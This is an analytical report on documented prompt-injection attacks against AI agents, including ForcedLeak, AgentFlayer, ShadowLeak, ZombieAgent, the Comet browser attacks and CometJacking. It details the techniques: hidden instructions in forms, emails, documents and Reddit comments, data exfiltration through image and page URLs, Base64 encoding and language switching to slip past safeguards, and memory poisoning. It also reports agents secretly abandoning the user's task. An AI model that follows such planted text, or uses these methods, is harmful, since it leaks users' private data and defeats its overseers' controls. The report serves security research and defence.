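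Varonis also found a flaw that needed no special link and, like EchoLeak, worked by indirect injection. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page containing hidden instructions, Copilot could save the attacker's text to its long-term memory while returning a normal summary. The text then influenced every later conversation until the user found and deleted it, and changing a password made no difference. Unlike EchoLeak, this attack required the user to point Copilot at the attacker's page.

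## How did ForcedLeak use a web form to reach Salesforce customer records?

ForcedLeak worked much like EchoLeak, with a web form in place of the email. A stranger filled in an enquiry form on a company's website, and the text went into the company's customer database. When an employee later asked the company's AI agent to deal with the enquiry, the agent's answer included an image whose URL contained other people's email addresses. The request for that image went to a server the researchers controlled.

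Noma Labs, the research team of the Israeli start-up Noma Security, found the flaw and carried out the attack only as a test. Its report (Noma Labs, 2025) is the only first-hand account, and most of the press coverage repeats it. Noma Security sells security for AI agents and had raised $100 million earlier that year, according to *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025).

### A form that writes to the database

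Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which is mainly a database of a company's customers, deals and correspondence. Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with that database. The security firm PromptArmor says these agents read CRM records, draft messages and take actions, then show their results inside the Salesforce web app.

Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature lets a company put a form on its website and saves each submission as a lead, a record of a possible customer. Companies use it to collect contacts at trade shows and in marketing campaigns, so the form has to accept text from strangers, who don't need an account to fill it in. If the company also runs Agentforce, a stranger can write into a database that its agent reads.

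Noma looked for a form field long enough to hold instructions. The name, company and email fields accept 40 or 80 characters, but the description field accepts 42,000. Noma's planted text took only about 400, so a much lower limit could still have let it in. A limit of 80 would have blocked it, but would also have blocked most genuine enquiries.

### What the employee asked for

Before planting any instructions in the form, Noma asked Agentforce what colour red and yellow make. The agent answered "orange", and Noma concluded that it wasn't restricted closely enough to Salesforce business. That weakness seems to be a side issue, because the harmful part of the attack was a request for sales data, which would have been on topic even for an agent confined to sales.

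The planted text was a short numbered list that began with harmless questions, followed by a request for the leads' email addresses and then a request for a preview image with those addresses in its URL.

Noma also wrote the employee's request, which asked the agent to check a particular lead, respond to the lead's questions and then draft an email to the lead with the results. A sales employee could realistically ask this, but Noma calls it the "final optimized prompt", and its wording helped the attack a good deal because it told the agent to answer whatever the lead had asked. A request to summarise the lead would have given the agent less reason to act on the lead's text. Noma doesn't report whether such a request would have worked, or how often the attack succeeded with the wording it chose.

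The wording also makes it harder to say whether the attacker changed the agent's goal. The agent was told to answer the lead's questions, and it did. Its mistake was to give one lead the addresses of the others and to put them in an image that would send them out. A human sales assistant would know not to do this without being told. The employee's request didn't forbid this, and the agent evidently didn't infer from the context that it shouldn't do it.

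The employee's request also created a second way for the data to leave, because the draft email was a reply to the lead, who was the attacker. If the draft repeated the agent's answers and the employee sent it without reading it carefully, the attacker would have received the stolen addresses by email. This would have been slower than the image, which didn't require anyone to send anything. Noma doesn't discuss this possibility.

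### The expired domain

Salesforce's page had a content security policy. The version Noma published allows images from about twenty sites, most of them belonging to Salesforce or to Slack, which Salesforce owns. Noma found that the registration of one of these domains had lapsed. It bought the domain for $5 and set up a server, rented from Amazon, to log every request.

A content security policy matches domain names but can't check who owns them. The employee's browser allowed requests to the domain even though Salesforce no longer controlled it, so it requested the image and sent the email addresses to Noma. Unlike the image in EchoLeak, this one didn't need a relay through another of the vendor's services.

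Noma says that the data could not have been stolen without getting round the policy. That is probably true of theft through the image, but the expired domain may not have been the only way to do it. The list also allowed images from Cloudinary, an image-hosting service, and from any address under Amazon's main cloud domain, and outsiders can rent space on both. Recovering the expired domain was necessary, but that alone would not have made the list safe.

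### Which part needed an agent?

The expired domain was an ordinary web configuration error that Salesforce could have made without building an agent, and a buyer could have misused it in other ways. On its own, it gave the buyer only a trusted place to host pictures. The attack also needed something inside Salesforce that would look up private data and write it into a picture's address.

The agent followed the instructions submitted through the form. Dataconomy (2025) reports a comparison with cross-site scripting, an attack in which someone leaves code in, say, a comment box and the browsers of later visitors run it. In both attacks, the text is stored and does its damage when somebody else opens it. Web developers can largely prevent cross-site scripting by converting the special characters in a comment so that the browser displays the code instead of running it. Language models have no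 equivalent of this protection, or of the blanks in a database query.

In ForcedLeak, the employee asked about one lead, and Noma says the system then queried the CRM for information on others. The planted text therefore seems to have caused at least one tool call that the employee's request did not require, whereas EchoLeak could take only what the user's question had already brought into the model's context. Noma doesn't name the tool or show the sequence of calls, so the evidence for the extra queries is a line in its summary and the addresses that reached its server.

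The report also leaves out whose access rights the agent used. If it used those of the employee who triggered the attack, the attacker could have reached only what that employee could open. If the agent had its own account with wider access, the attacker could also have obtained records the employee couldn't open.

The employee made one request and clicked nothing, so ForcedLeak is zero-click in the same sense as EchoLeak. Ravia, whose team found EchoLeak, told The Hacker News (2025) that ForcedLeak was a variant of it and that such flaws were "endemic to RAG-based agents". The two attacks do get instructions in and data out in closely similar ways. The extra query is the main reason to treat ForcedLeak as more of an agent attack, but it is a weaker reason than Noma's claim that agents present a "fundamentally different" attack surface would suggest.

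### The repair

Noma reported the flaw to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later without giving a date for a fix. On 8 September, Salesforce began enforcing a list of trusted URLs for Agentforce and its related Einstein AI products. It also regained control of the expired domain. Noma published its findings on 25 September.

PromptArmor explains that the new control removes any URL that is not on the trusted list when the Salesforce web app displays an agent's response. This should stop an image like Noma's from reaching the browser, so preventing the theft no longer depends on the content security policy alone. According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, administrators had to add every outside domain their agents legitimately used or risk disrupting their service. The list will tend to grow as companies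 connect more services. Salesforce's instructions for a newer product, *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, give Google's document site, which anyone can use, as the example of an address to add.

Salesforce described the list in its notice as protection against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection". It did not claim to have stopped the injection itself. In a statement to reporters, it said it had released patches to keep agents' output from going to untrusted URLs, and called the security landscape for prompt injection "complex and evolving".

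Between Noma's report and the repair, Salesforce made changes on 14 and 25 August that required Agentforce to ask for human confirmation before certain actions, such as updating a customer's contact details, cancelling an order or resetting a password, according to its *Security Advisories*. Salesforce presented this as a precaution against prompt injection and did not mention Noma. The change would not have prevented ForcedLeak, because the agent only read records and wrote an answer. Asking permission every time it did that would make the assistant very tiresome to use.

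No account of ForcedLeak reports that criminals used it. Salesforce did not address this in its statement, whereas Microsoft said that EchoLeak had affected no customers. Noma advised companies to search their leads for submissions containing unusual instructions, which is a sensible check because the planted text stays in the record. Salesforce customers suffered data thefts in 2025, and Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* mentions them as a reason to take the flaw seriously, but it does not link them to ForcedLeak.

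### A score without a CVE

According to Dataconomy, Noma assigned the severity score of 9.4 out of 10 itself. Hackread reports that the score rose from 9.1 to 9.4, but neither Hackread nor Noma explains the change. The individual ratings behind the two scores are not public, so it is unclear whether Noma changed its view of the attack or only how it scored it.

The score of 9.4 looks high for what Noma demonstrated. Under version 3.1 of the scoring system, which Microsoft and the NVD used for EchoLeak, a flaw that only lets an attacker read data can score at most 8.6. If Noma used that version, it must also have counted some power to change data or disrupt the service. Its report says attackers could manipulate CRM records and establish lasting access, but its test only collected email addresses.

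ForcedLeak doesn't appear to have a CVE number. BeyondMachines' *Critical flaw in Salesforce Agentforce enables data exfiltration through AI agent exploitation* described one as pending in 2025, but Noma's report gives none, and Salesforce's public list of advisories still had no entry for the flaw in July 2026. Without a vendor advisory or an independent assessment, Noma's score can't be compared with another.

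### The same form, a year later

Two further findings in 2026 involved public forms and Agentforce. In April, Capsule Security reported prompt injection flaws in Agentforce and in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, and both vendors issued patches. The summary in OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), which the OECD's incident monitor generated with AI, describes only flaws that researchers discovered, although the title suggests that data leaked.

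The second finding is more informative because it tested the ForcedLeak repair. On 24 September 2026, almost exactly a year after Noma's report, the security company Zenity published an attack it called SalesBleed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* explains that the attacker again planted instructions through a Web-to-Lead form, and an agent followed them when it later processed the record. This time the attacker requested company names and deal sizes. Zenity also named the tool the agent used, Query Records, and said the attacker could have requested anything the tool could reach, typically including accounts and contacts.

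To get the data past the trusted-URL check, Zenity used the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to find a site's numerical address from its name. A lookup normally ends at a server chosen by the domain's owner, so an attacker who owns a domain can receive stolen data as part of the name being looked up, even if no image or page loads.

Zenity describes SalesBleed as needing no interaction from the victim, whereas ForcedLeak needed an employee to ask about the lead. It is unclear how large this difference is, because one of the conditions Zenity lists is that the agent can show links or images in a user interface. Somebody may therefore still have had to be using the agent when the data left.

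Zenity reported the flaws in June. Salesforce resolved them on 18 August, when it finished closing the gap in the URL check, according to Infosecurity Magazine. As in 2025, the fix blocked the channel through which data could leave. Zenity warned that any other agent that meets the same conditions is exposed, and those conditions amount to what Willison calls the lethal trifecta.

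## What did the attacks on ChatGPT's connectors add?

Two attacks on ChatGPT in 2025 showed more clearly than EchoLeak or ForcedLeak that planted text can make an assistant use its tools. In AgentFlayer, which Zenity (2025) presented on 6 August, hidden text in a document made ChatGPT search the victim's Google Drive for secret keys. In ShadowLeak, which the security company Radware (2025) published on 18 September, an email made ChatGPT's research agent open a web page on the researchers' server. The page's address contained private data from the victim's mailbox.

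Both attacks relied on connectors, through which ChatGPT works with the access of the user who set them up.

### AgentFlayer: a search nobody asked for

Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury and researcher Tamir Ishay Sharbat presented AgentFlayer, a set of attacks on several companies' products, at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. The attack on ChatGPT started with an ordinary-looking document that contained instructions in tiny white type.

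According to Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, the attacker then waits for someone to upload the document and ask for a summary, as people often do with files from outside. An insider could also plant the text in documents that colleagues already use. SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation* describes a more direct route, in which the attacker needs only the victim's email address to share the file with them.

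The researchers wrote the hidden text as if it came from the user. It began with fake end-of-document markers, so that the rest would look like a message from outside the document. The supposed user then said the request for a summary had been a mistake, and that they were a developer who urgently needed some API keys from their Drive. An API key is a string of characters that identifies a program to an online service, and a thief can often use it like a password. The text also told ChatGPT to put the keys in the address of an image and not to mention the change of plan.

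ChatGPT searched the Drive and found the keys. Summarising one document didn't require this search, and the keys were in a different file, so the planted text must have caused the tool call. The evidence for the extra query in ForcedLeak was much weaker. The attacker in the ChatGPT case also chose what to look for, which EchoLeak's attacker couldn't do.

AgentFlayer fits the narrow reading of Agent Goal Hijack better than the two earlier attacks because the planted text instructed ChatGPT to abandon the user's task. This makes the theft easier to notice, since a victim who asked for a summary and received an unexplained picture might well become suspicious.

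### How the image passed OpenAI's check

The first attempt failed because an OpenAI service called url_safe rejected the image's address, which was on the researchers' server. ChatGPT displays images written in Markdown, as Copilot did, but it first sent the address to url_safe and loaded the image only if the service approved it.

OpenAI had added this check, called url_safe, because of an older report. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger recalls that he told OpenAI about data theft through images in early 2023 and that it showed little interest. Microsoft fixed the same problem in its Bing chatbot that May with a content security policy. OpenAI introduced url_safe in December 2023 but didn't explain how it decided which addresses were safe. Rehberger later found ways past it and discovered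 that ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps didn't use it.

Zenity Labs found that url_safe accepted images from Azure Blob Storage, Microsoft's cloud file storage service. Azure can log every request for a stored file, including any extra text in the address. The researchers put a harmless picture in their own storage space and changed the planted instructions so that ChatGPT added the keys to the picture's address. When ChatGPT displayed the picture, the victim's browser requested it, and the keys appeared in the researchers' log.

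EchoLeak needed a Microsoft service to pass the request on. In the attacks on ChatGPT's connectors, the attacker could rent space under a trusted domain and receive the request there directly. Salesforce's policy had the same weakness.

The Zenity Labs post shows the attack working but gives no success rate. Its "0click" label is debatable. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes the AgentFlayer set as a mixture of zero-click and one-click attacks. The ChatGPT attack is zero-click in the sense that uploading a file is ordinary use of the assistant, but the victim still has to choose the attacker's document. Ravia had stressed that EchoLeak did not require this. Radware later used "one-click" for an attack in which the user gives ChatGPT a hostile file.

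### What Zenity showed against other products

The demonstrations against other products were more varied, and several did not involve images. Salesforce's assistant Einstein did not read the results of its own tool calls, a restriction meant to prevent prompt injection. Zenity Labs bypassed this by planting instructions in customer records, which Einstein followed later when a user asked a related question. Outsiders could create those records through features that turn an email or web form into a support case. The attack changed the email addresses in customer cases to route the company's correspondence through the attacker's server. For Copilot Studio, Zenity attacked its own simplified copy of a customer-service agent used by the consultancy McKinsey. According to an account published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the attack extracted the copy's entire knowledge source,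 which had only about ten rows, and the copy's tools included a connection to Salesforce customer data. SecurityWeek also reports that malicious tickets in Jira, a system for tracking work, made the coding assistant Cursor collect login credentials, and that planted text made Google's Gemini show the attacker's bank account instead of a customer's.

Zenity's research summary, *AgentFlayer*, also describes attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot through planted Teams messages and shared documents. These cases support the general point that an injection can misuse whatever tools an assistant has, but they are weaker evidence about particular companies. Zenity found more than 3,000 internet-facing Copilot Studio agents, but these are only possible targets, since it did not test its attack on all of them.

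Zenity told SecurityWeek that the ChatGPT and Copilot Studio flaws had been patched and that the other vendors had declined to fix theirs. Salesforce disputed this, saying it had fixed the Einstein flaw on 11 July, almost four weeks before the conference. Google also disagreed, saying its recent defences fixed this type of problem and that attackers rarely used the technique in practice.

### ShadowLeak: a page visit from OpenAI's servers

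Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that OpenAI launched in February 2025, spends five to thirty minutes on one request. It searches, decides which pages and documents to read, and writes a report with its sources. With Gmail connected and web access on, it can combine a person's mail with material from the internet. These abilities make it much closer to a full agent than the copilots in the earlier attacks.

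Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on a user with both features enabled. The researchers sent an email that looked like a routine message about a company restructuring. An attacker could hide instructions in such an email as tiny or white text. The inbox also held a genuine human resources message containing an employee's name and address. The user then asked for deep research on the day's emails about the process for new employees.

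The agent read both messages. According to the planted instructions, the report would be incomplete without a status shown on a lookup page for employee records. To open the page, the agent had to include the employee's name and address in the URL. The page was on the researchers' server, so opening it sent them the data.

The user had already asked the agent to read the mail, so the attacker didn't need an extra search to find the data. The attacker needed the planted text to make the agent visit the page, which sent the data out. In AgentFlayer, by contrast, the planted text caused the search, and an image in the answer carried the result.

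Radware didn't change the user's goal but presented the theft as part of the task. This was effective because Deep Research decides for itself which sources a report needs. Radware's test request also told the agent to check every source that might supply information, and this wording helped the attack, as the wording of Noma's request did in ForcedLeak. According to Radware's shorter advisory, a request to summarise the day's emails could also trigger the attack, but the main account doesn't report a separate test of that wording.

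### From refusals to a reliable attack

Radware also reported its failed attempts. The agent refused a plain instruction to send personal data to an outside address, and it also refused when the email claimed that the user had requested the transfer.

The researchers then noticed that the agent searched online for a suspicious address instead of opening it. They asked the agent what tools it had and learned of one that opens web pages directly. Part of the model's reasoning was also visible, so they could see what it did with each version of the email and adjust the next one.

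When the email named the tool, the agent sometimes tried to use it, but the request often failed. Radware suspected further restrictions on unfamiliar addresses. The researchers therefore told the agent that a poor network connection was causing the failures and that it should keep trying. Some requests then got through, but some of those arrived without the personal data.

The last change was to have the agent encode the data in Base64, a standard way of rewriting data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Anyone can decode it, but the email described it as a security measure. Radware thinks this worked because the model encoded the data before passing on the address, so the software that made the request received only a harmless-looking string. This is a guess, since Radware couldn't inspect those systems. The model may also have been more likely to send data described as secure.

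Radware's advisory *ShadowLeak* (2025) reports that a simple instruction with a plain address succeeded about half the time. Adding urgency and an address that resembled a compliance check raised the success rate considerably. The final version worked every time "in repeated tests", but the advisory doesn't give the number of trials.

OpenAI later published a lower success rate. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) quotes much of the email in Radware's appendix, without naming Radware in the text, and gives the same user request apart from punctuation. It reports that the attack worked 50% of the time in testing, but not how many trials there were, who ran them or when. The two companies may have measured different emails, because Radware had sent an improved version the day after its first report and OpenAI's quotation stops before the address. They may also have tested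 different versions of the model. OpenAI's figure supports the claim that the attack worked, but not the claim that it always did.

### Why the victim's company sees nothing

ShadowLeak was a service-side leak, so it needed neither an image nor the victim's browser. The model generated a request for a page, and software on OpenAI's servers fetched it, which sent the data out before the user received a report.

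Defenders have fewer chances to stop this than a leak through an image. A company can set rules for its employees' browsers, monitor their laptops and inspect traffic on its network. Any of these could in principle catch an image request, although EchoLeak showed that a trusted relay can make one look harmless. None of them can detect or block ShadowLeak's request, which goes from OpenAI's servers to the attacker's. Radware's advisory explains this correctly but mistakenly describes EchoLeak as an attack through the ChatGPT client.

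Radware also says it saw no restriction on the addresses the agent could open comparable to url_safe's restriction on images. This seems slightly inconsistent with its earlier remark that security restrictions had probably caused some of the failed requests. If there were restrictions, they did not stop the final version of the attack.

The leak can fairly be called "invisible" to the company, but some evidence remained elsewhere. The attacker's email, including its hidden text, stayed in the mailbox, and OpenAI's own servers had made the request. It is less clear what the user could have seen. Radware says the interface showed no sign of the leak, but its researchers had followed parts of the agent's reasoning while developing the attack.

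| | AgentFlayer | ShadowLeak |
|---|---|---|
| What the user did | Gave ChatGPT the attacker's document and asked for a summary | Asked Deep Research for a report on the day's emails |
| Tool calls the planted text caused | A search of Google Drive | One or more visits to the attacker's page |
| Access rights used | The user's, through the Google Drive connector | The user's, through the Gmail connector |
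| How the data left | In an image address that the user's browser requested from Azure | In a page address that OpenAI's servers requested |
| Success rate | None given | 100% according to Radware, 50% according to OpenAI |
| Repair | By August 2025 | Early August 2025 |

Radware demonstrated ShadowLeak only with Gmail, but argues that the same pattern applies to every connector Deep Research can use, including file stores, calendars and code repositories. That seems likely, since the agent reads text from all of them and uses the same browsing tool with each.

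### The repair and ZombieAgent

Radware reported ShadowLeak on 18 June through Bugcrowd, a company that handles vulnerability reports for other companies. Radware says OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling the researchers and marked it as resolved on 3 September. In its press release, Radware still praised OpenAI's collaboration.

On 26 September, eight days after publishing ShadowLeak, Radware reported a way around OpenAI's new protection, and it published the findings in January 2026 as *ZombieAgent*. According to that report, the protection let ChatGPT open a web address only exactly as it had received it. That blocks the trick used in ShadowLeak, where the agent had to build an address from the employee's details.

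Radware got around this by supplying all the addresses in advance. The malicious email listed a separate address for every letter and digit, and told ChatGPT to open them in the order that spelled out the stolen text. Each address was complete and contained nothing private, but the sequence of visits revealed the data. To keep the characters in order, the researchers also made versions of the addresses numbered by position. A block of ten characters needs 360 addresses, 36 for each position. Rehberger had described the basic idea of using one address per letter in 2023.

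ZombieAgent could also persist through ChatGPT's long-term memory, despite two OpenAI safeguards. ChatGPT couldn't use memory in a chat after using a connector, so it couldn't save instructions from an email it had read through Gmail. It also wouldn't open an attacker's address stored in memory. But Radware found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use a connector afterwards.

The attacker therefore started with a file. When the user gave it to ChatGPT, hidden instructions made ChatGPT save two rules in memory. It was to look up a particular email from the attacker whenever the user wrote a message, and to remember any sensitive information the user shared. The addresses were in the email, so the memory contained none to block. From then on, ChatGPT followed the attacker's instructions before answering each message, even in a new chat. Radware also used the memory to alter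 a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

This lasting change goes beyond the earlier thefts, which ended with one answer or one report, and is the kind that OWASP's entry on memory poisoning covers. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* says in its opening that all this happens "without user interaction", but the persistent version required the user to share a file, which Radware itself counts as a click. Radware (2026) is also imprecise in its press release, which says a single email could start a "worm-like" campaign. In the published demonstration, ChatGPT leaked email addresses from the inbox and the attacker's server sent the new messages. For the attack to continue, each recipient would also have to use ChatGPT with a connected mailbox. The press release also says attackers are "already exploiting" the blind spot around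 such agents, but names no incident.

The evidence for the attack itself is better. Radware again claims complete success without giving the number of trials, but Bugcrowd reproduced the attack on 30 September, according to the researchers' timeline. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, almost twelve weeks after the report. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* repeats Radware's account that OpenAI introduced the rule against altered addresses in response to the earlier kind of theft.

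### What OpenAI changed next

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (28 January 2026) explains a stricter approach. It argues that lists of trusted sites are inadequate, partly because a trusted site may redirect a visitor elsewhere. AgentFlayer's use of Azure is another reason not to rely on such lists. OpenAI now runs a crawler that records public web addresses and has no access to users' conversations. An agent can load an address automatically if that exact address is in the record. Otherwise, ChatGPT either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user before opening the address.

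This check should stop the methods used in AgentFlayer and ShadowLeak, because a URL containing a victim's API key or home address would almost certainly not be in the record. It would also stop ZombieAgent if the attacker had created the URLs recently. In March 2026, OpenAI said the check covered searches and page visits in Deep Research, which closes the gap Radware had described between images and the agent's own browsing.

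A patient attacker may still be able to extract some data. Rehberger notes on Embrace The Red that anyone with a large website probably already has 36 pages indexed, enough for one per letter and digit. He suggests preventing an agent from opening the same address twice in a session, so that repeated letters would be lost. ZombieAgent's numbered addresses would get around that limit because each is opened only once, though the attacker would first have to get hundreds of pages indexed. Rehberger had not tested the current system, but he regards the change as a significant improvement.

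OpenAI says that most of the attacks it knows of fail because it has trained its models to refuse them, and that the address check is for when an agent is persuaded anyway. The agent refused the instructions in Radware's first two emails but complied after a few changes of wording. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker whom some callers will deceive, and says the system around the agent should limit the damage when they do.

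## What happened when Perplexity's Comet browser read a hostile page?

In August 2025, Brave published a demonstration in which a comment on a Reddit page made Comet, an agentic browser from the AI search company Perplexity, give an attacker the means to take over the user's Perplexity account. The user had only asked for a summary of the page. The assistants in the earlier attacks could reach whatever the vendor or the user had connected to them, but Comet could open any website where the user was logged in, and it used three in the theft.

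### Browsing as the user

Perplexity launched Comet in July 2025 for subscribers to its $200-a-month plan and some subscribers to a cheaper one, according to Windows Central's *A perfect trust chain gone rogue*. Its assistant works in a sidebar next to the open page. It can read the page and the browsing history and operate the browser much as a person would, according to Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026). Perplexity had hired Trail of Bits, a security firm, to test Comet before the launch.

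When someone logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request so that the user doesn't have to enter the password again. Comet's assistant works in the user's own browser, so sites where the user is logged in treat the assistant as the user.

Browsers have long prevented one site from misusing a person's logins on another. Under the same-origin policy, code on a page from one origin (roughly, one website) can't read or change pages from a different origin. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) gives the example of a malicious site open in one tab and a bank in another. The malicious site can't access the bank's page or cookies, even if it embeds the bank's page inside its own.

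However, the policy restricts web pages, not the person using them. Ana, whose copilot leaked the alarm code in the invented example, could read her bank balance in one tab and type it into a comment box in another, and her browser would rightly allow it. An agent acting as Ana can likewise read a hostile page, open the bank's page, and copy text between them without either page breaking the policy. Whether it does depends on how the model interprets her request, which is what an injection tries to change. Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington conclude that in such browsers the policy is "reduced to the strength of the agent's defenses against prompt injections".

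### From a Reddit comment to a login code

Chaikin and Sahib trace the flaw to the way Comet handled a request for a summary. It passed part of the page to the model without distinguishing the page's text from the user's instructions. In their demonstration, the planted instructions were in a comment under a Reddit post, behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. The user opened the post and clicked Comet's button for summarising the current page. The comment then made the assistant take these steps:

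1. It opened the user's account page on Perplexity's website and read the user's email address.
2. It opened a second version of Perplexity's address and began to log in with that email address, so Perplexity emailed the user a one-time code.
3. It opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the code.
4. It replied to the Reddit comment with the email address and the code.

The attacker could then read the reply and use the code to enter the account.

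In the second step, the attacker had to get Perplexity to send a login code even though the user was already logged in. A domain name can also be written with a full stop at the end, and the browser correctly treats that version as a different domain. The user's existing login didn't apply there, so Perplexity offered a new one, which let the attacker get the code.

The assistant relied on the user's logins to Perplexity and Gmail to collect the data, and presumably on the user's Reddit login to post the reply. The attacker didn't need a password, and none left the browser.

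The attack used Reddit both to deliver the malicious instructions and to collect the stolen data, so the attacker didn't need a server. A content security policy wouldn't have helped, because the assistant sent the data by posting an ordinary comment. But the comment was public, so another reader could have used the code first, and the user could have found an odd comment under their own name. One-time codes also usually expire quickly, so a real attacker would have had to watch the thread, though a simple program could do that.

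Brave's attack was zero-click in the sense used for EchoLeak, since the user clicked only the assistant's own summary button. The user still had to visit the right page, whereas EchoLeak's attacker could email a chosen person. But anyone can comment on a popular Reddit thread, and its readers have no reason to distrust the site.

The planted text caused a longer chain of actions than in the other 2025 thefts, and each step depended on an earlier one. The assistant couldn't request the code without the email address, or read the code before Perplexity had sent it. Of the attacks so far, this one most clearly needed an agent, because a copilot that wrote a single answer could not have completed it.

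Chaikin and Sahib published a video of the attack but no success rate, so it is unclear how often Comet would have followed the instructions in the comment.

### A repair that did not hold

Brave found and reported the flaw on 25 July. Perplexity acknowledged it and made an initial fix two days later, but Brave tested Comet again on 28 July and found the fix incomplete. On 13 August, the flaw appeared to be gone, and Brave published its findings a week later. It then updated the post to say that further testing had shown Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated this kind of attack, and that Brave had reported it again.

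Perplexity's head of communications said the vulnerability "is fixed" and that the company had worked directly with Brave to repair it, according to PPC Land's *comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. Both companies may be right, because Perplexity could have blocked the attack that Brave demonstrated while leaving Comet open to variations on it. Brave didn't say which variations still worked.

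Brave, which makes a competing browser, also had a commercial interest in the finding. It was building a similar feature for its assistant, Leo, which it advertised in the same post as preserving privacy and security. Willison thought Brave was in no position to criticize Perplexity. Brave had recommended that the browser separate the user's instructions from the page's text before sending both to the model. Willison replied that, despite many attempts, nobody had shown a convincing way to make a model tell them apart. He expected that no one could build such a product safely, which would apply to Leo as well.

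Perplexity's own consultants, Trail of Bits, had already seen much the same thing, so the finding doesn't depend on trusting Brave. In April 2025, three months before the launch, they developed five attacks on Comet. In each, the user asked for a summary of a page, and the assistant sent the user's Gmail messages to the researchers' server.

One of these attacks used the assistant's ability to follow links to mislead it. According to the page, its text was split into several fragments that the assistant had to fetch and combine before writing the summary. One fragment's address redirected the assistant to Gmail. The assistant then combined the user's mail with the other fragments and submitted the result, following the page's instructions. The redirect caused the theft, since the procedure was otherwise a plausible way to summarise a page.

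Another attack used a fake system warning, which the researchers had accidentally misspelled in three places. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant identified the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. This is hard to explain, and it suggests that the assistant's response to one wording reveals little about its response to another.

Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said the audit had helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Brave's demonstration came within weeks of that launch and began with the same request for a summary. Perplexity may well have closed the specific gaps that Trail of Bits found, but the underlying weakness remained.

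### Screenshots and plain visits

Brave published two more findings on 21 October 2025. Comet let users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib hid instructions in an image as faint blue text on a yellow background, which a person would hardly notice. When the user took a screenshot, Comet extracted the text and passed it to the model along with the user's question. A filter that checks only a web page's text would have missed the hidden instructions.

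The other finding was that Fellou, a smaller agentic browser, resisted hidden instructions to some extent but still trusted visible ones. It sent a page's content to its model as soon as the user asked it to go there, even if the user didn't request a summary. Willison (2025) showed output from the demonstration in which the assistant opened Gmail to find the title of a recent message, which it was then to put in a web address. Sending the title this way resembles ShadowLeak, although the request would come from the victim's own browser.

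Both attacks were zero-click in the same sense as Brave's first one, since taking a screenshot or asking to visit a site is ordinary use. Chaikin and Sahib describe the danger of the Comet attack in general terms, as malicious use of the browser's tools, and don't name any data they took.

Brave reported the Fellou flaw on 20 August and the screenshot flaw on 1 October, but listed no fix for either in its timelines. Willison also couldn't tell whether the companies had fixed them.

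### CometJacking began with a click

LayerX, a browser-security company, found an attack on Comet that it called CometJacking. The attack needed no hostile page, because the attacker sent the victim a link with a question for the assistant already filled in. Varonis later used the same method on Copilot.

LayerX also found that a setting in the address controlled where the assistant looked for its answer. If the setting had a value that Perplexity didn't recognise, the assistant consulted its memory of the user instead of searching the web. An attacker could then use the planted question to request anything the assistant had helped with, such as an email it had rewritten or an appointment it had made, as well as data from connected services. Perplexity had checks to stop the assistant from sending out sensitive data, but LayerX got past them with Base64 encoding, as Radware had done in ShadowLeak.

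In its tests, LayerX took the user's calendar invitations and the messages in a connected email account. The victim had to click a link in these tests, so the attack was not zero-click. LayerX mentions that a silent redirect could also open the link's address without a deliberate click.

CometJacking took data from Comet's memory and connectors. It didn't depend on Comet visiting two sites as the user, so the same-origin policy had little to do with it, although it is easy to group with Brave's attack because both targeted Comet.

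LayerX reported its findings on 27 August 2025. Perplexity replied that it found no security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". That decision is hard to defend if the attack worked as LayerX described. Microsoft treated Reprompt, a very similar attack, as a flaw and fixed it.

### A calendar invitation that opened local files

Zenity, the company behind AgentFlayer, announced a further set of attacks on 3 March 2026, called PleaseFix, which affected agentic browsers from several makers (Zenity, 2026). One of the attacks went beyond websites to the files on the victim's computer.

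Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes how researchers got Comet's assistant to send them the contents of a file on a user's computer without the user's knowledge. They sent the user a calendar invitation with ordinary meeting details at the top, many blank lines below them, and instructions at the bottom. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the instructions sent the assistant to the researchers' website, supposedly to complete the acceptance. The website then directed it to the computer's files as part of a treasure hunt. The assistant could open local folders by their addresses, as a user can in a browser. It found a file of dummy passwords, read it, and opened a page on the researchers' server with the file's contents in the address.

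The researchers had extracted the developer's instructions to Comet and copied the format it used for internal reminders. They also wrote the website's instructions in Hebrew because switching languages made Comet's safeguards easier to bypass. Zenity Labs calls the general technique "intent collision", in which the agent combines the user's request and the attacker's instructions into one plan. The term fits Trail of Bits' fragments attack equally well.

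Zenity Labs calls this attack zero-click, which is fair by the usual standard because accepting an invitation is routine. It is closer to EchoLeak than Brave's attack was, since the attacker can send the invitation to a particular victim. The researchers give no success rate. They explain that an attacker can refine the wording on their own accounts as often as they like until it works reliably, and then needs only one attempt on the real target.

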